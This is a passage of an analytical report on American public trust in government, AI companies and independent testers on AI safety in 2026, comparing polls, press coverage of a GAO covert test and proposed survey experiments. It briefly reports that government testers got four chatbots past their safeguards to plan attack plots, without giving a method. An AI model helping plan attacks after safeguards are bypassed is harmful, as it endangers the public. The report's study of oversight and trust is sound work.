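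Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) is the most relevant source because Verasight conducted it while Fable 5 was offline. Verasight asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more "to determine whether the model is safe", and who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety.

| Survey | Dates | Sample | Question | Experts | Government | Companies |
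|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025 | US adults | Who should run safety tests? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025 | 51,993 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | 43% | 20% | 15% |
| Fox News | 12–15 Dec 2025 | 1,001 | Who should oversee AI? | Not offered | 61% | 28% |
| AIPI | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 | Who should lead on safety standards? | Not offered | 62% | 24% |
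| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 | Who should have the final say in disputes? | Not offered | 49% | 15% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 | Whom do you trust more on this model? | Not offered | 30% | 14% |

In the last row, the remaining 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, which is unsurprising because only 51 percent had heard of Claude. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that twice as many Americans trusted the government as trusted Anthropic. That ratio is correct, but it describes only the minority who chose a side. The question also had no "neither" option, so people who distrusted both had to pick one or say they weren't familiar enough.

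Republicans and Democrats differed on whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more, but hardly at all on who should have the final say. Among Republicans, 38 percent trusted the government more and 9 percent trusted Anthropic more. Democrats also leaned towards the government, but less strongly. Of Democrats, 53 percent said the government should have the final say, as did 52 percent of Republicans. People's views on who should decide don't seem to depend on who is in office, but their views on whether those in office are right about a particular case seem more partisan.

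People can also want the government to decide while doubting that it will decide well. In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), two thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. Republicans were divided, while most Democrats and independents were doubtful. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC survey in which about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI.

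Trust in the companies is low in both parties. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a Demand Progress poll of 2,257 likely voters, in which 8 percent of Democrats, 9 percent of independents and 18 percent of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Demand Progress campaigns against the industry's influence, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with care.

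Independent review has the broadest support. In Verasight's survey, 89 percent of people, including 91 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of Republicans, wanted third parties to review the most powerful models before deployment. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the question had no "unsure" option, which 35 percent chose when asked who should settle disputes. Support may also fall when specific experts are named. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

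### Before and after the summer

In March 2026, 55 percent of 1,397 adults told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the figure for the same question was 53 percent by the end of September. Opinion had therefore soured before the Fable 5 order, the British test and the attack on Hugging Face. Comparing only 2025 with September 2026 would show a nine-point rise, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the disputes.

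A difference of two points is well within the margin of error. If the September poll was about as precise as the one in March, the true change could be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. The question is also about harm, and a person can expect AI to do harm while trusting the regulator, or the reverse. Quinnipiac did ask about trust in September, and 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But a single poll can't show that the events of the summer lowered trust, and surveys in late 2025 had already found very little of it.

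Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,152 adults, found that trust in AI was low and largely unchanged from 2025. The survey was too early to capture any reaction to Hugging Face. In a September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves. CBS News' report on its May poll had focused on the government, so the two polls don't show a trend in views of either AI companies or the government.

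National polls could also miss an effect because few people followed the disputes. Suppose the Fable 5 affair lowered trust by 10 points among the 44 percent who took a side in Verasight's survey and left everyone else's trust unchanged. The national figure would drop by a little over 4 points, which a poll of Quinnipiac's size might well miss.

### How the press reported the GAO's findings

Most people who knew of the GAO's covert test probably learned about it from the news, and the accounts differed a good deal. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026), ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) and the Scripps News article addressed a general audience. FedScoop and MeriTalk mainly serve readers who work with government technology.

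| Outlet | Safeguards in the headline | Companies' side | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindustan Times | Chatbots "fail" safety tests | They have improved their products | None reported |
| ABC News | Attack plots "despite safeguards" | They have improved their products | One test per platform |
| Scripps News | Not mentioned | Quotes from their letters, including Anthropic's request for details | None reported |
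| FedScoop | Not mentioned | Several objections, including the missing baseline | Only as Anthropic's objections |
| MeriTalk | Not mentioned | OpenAI's question about where details came from | Too few trials, no comparison between platforms |

A reader who saw only the five headlines would have learned of a government finding but not that a company disputed anything.

"Failed" and "bypassed" describe the same event, but "bypassed" implies that getting past the safeguards took effort. The GAO's Kevin Walsh said the safeguards "didn't work", so "failed" is fair. Hindustan Times went further by describing a failed safety test, which suggests a pass mark, and the GAO didn't set one. The article relied partly on Senator Hassan's press release and another newspaper's report, which may explain why it includes so little about the test's limits.

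Outlets with smaller or more specialised audiences didn't always report the objections and the limits more fully. IBTimes UK gave one of the fullest accounts. Cybernews interviewed Walsh at length for *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) and stressed that the guardrails had failed in all four tests. Half a dozen articles are too few to characterise the press, but they suggest that the companies' objections reached specialists more reliably than the general public.

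### Two expectations about open disagreement

One view is that public disputes lower trust in everyone involved. Most people can't check a claim about a jailbreak, so they may conclude that neither side is reliable when a government and a company contradict each other. *Tech's own goal*, an IPS Journal essay on AI and public trust, makes a related argument from other technologies. The share of Americans who considered genetically modified food safe fell to 37 percent by 2014 and 27 percent by 2020. The share who thought vaccination extremely important fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 40 percent in 2024, which the essay attributes mainly to falling trust in institutions.

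These trends come from other fields and have many possible causes, and they are a poor comparison for a dispute between experts. About 88 percent of scientists in one survey considered genetically modified food safe, but the public lost confidence anyway. This shows that broad scientific agreement is not enough to protect trust, but not how open disagreement affects it.

The opposite view is that a dispute shows the checks are working. A tester that always confirmed what developers said would seem to be under their influence, so a published finding against a developer should raise trust in the tester, even if it lowers trust in the developer. Walsh told Cybernews that the GAO had debated whether to release its findings, and that keeping quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand". On this view, the reports that NIST and CAISI withheld did not build trust because nobody could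 see the check. The Fable 5 order is a poor test of this view because the government never published its evidence.

The polls don't clearly support either view. They show neither a collapse in trust after the summer nor new faith in the testers. Strong support for independent review does not establish the second view, because people can want checks without feeling reassured when a check finds something wrong. The explanation that best fits the numbers is that most people didn't follow the disputes and many of those who did already distrusted the companies. Only 8 percent of Democrats trusted companies to put safety first, so trust among them had little room to fall.

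### How to measure the effect

None of these surveys isolates the effect of a dispute. Verasight's included a randomised experiment on another subject, a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. About half the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the rest read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64 percent with his name and 69 percent without it. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 points after allowing for the survey's weighting, so there could be no overall effect. Among Republicans, support was 48 percent with the name and 59 percent without, a gap that is probably not due to chance if they made up about a third of the sample. The experiment measured support for a policy, but it suggests that some readers could reject a safety finding simply because of whose name is on it.

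A similar experiment could test the two views directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of four accounts of the same model:

- The developer says its safeguards work.
- The developer says so, and an independent evaluator agrees.
- The developer says so, and a government tester disputes it.
- The government tester disputes it, and an independent evaluator then publishes a verdict.

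All participants would then rate the developer, the government tester, independent evaluators and a rival developer on the same scale. If disputes lower trust in all four, their ratings should be lower after the third account than after the first. If disputes convince people that checks work, the tester's rating should be higher. In September, 24 percent of people had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 24 to 19 percent, the study would need about 1,060 people for each account, or over 4,200 in all. It should question them again a few weeks later, because a reaction to a paragraph may not last.

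Researchers could also study the real disputes with data that pollsters already collect. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 people its core questions on AI in February and March, and asked a similar number from 16 June to 19 July. The second survey began four days after the Fable 5 order and ended before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The timing suits a study of the order, but much else happened in the three months between the surveys, including the release of the first Mythos model.

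Daily data would narrow the gap. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) draws on a daily survey, in more than 40 countries, of how far people trust particular AI brands to do the right thing. Researchers could compare the change in trust in Anthropic after 12 June with the change for its rivals, preferably adding companies outside AI or countries where the dispute got little coverage. If the dispute lowered trust in every AI company, as the first view predicts, a comparison with rivals alone would hide that effect. Comparisons between countries would have to use changes in trust over the same few weeks, because countries start from different levels. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Southeast Asians trust their governments to regulate AI more than North Americans and Europeans do.
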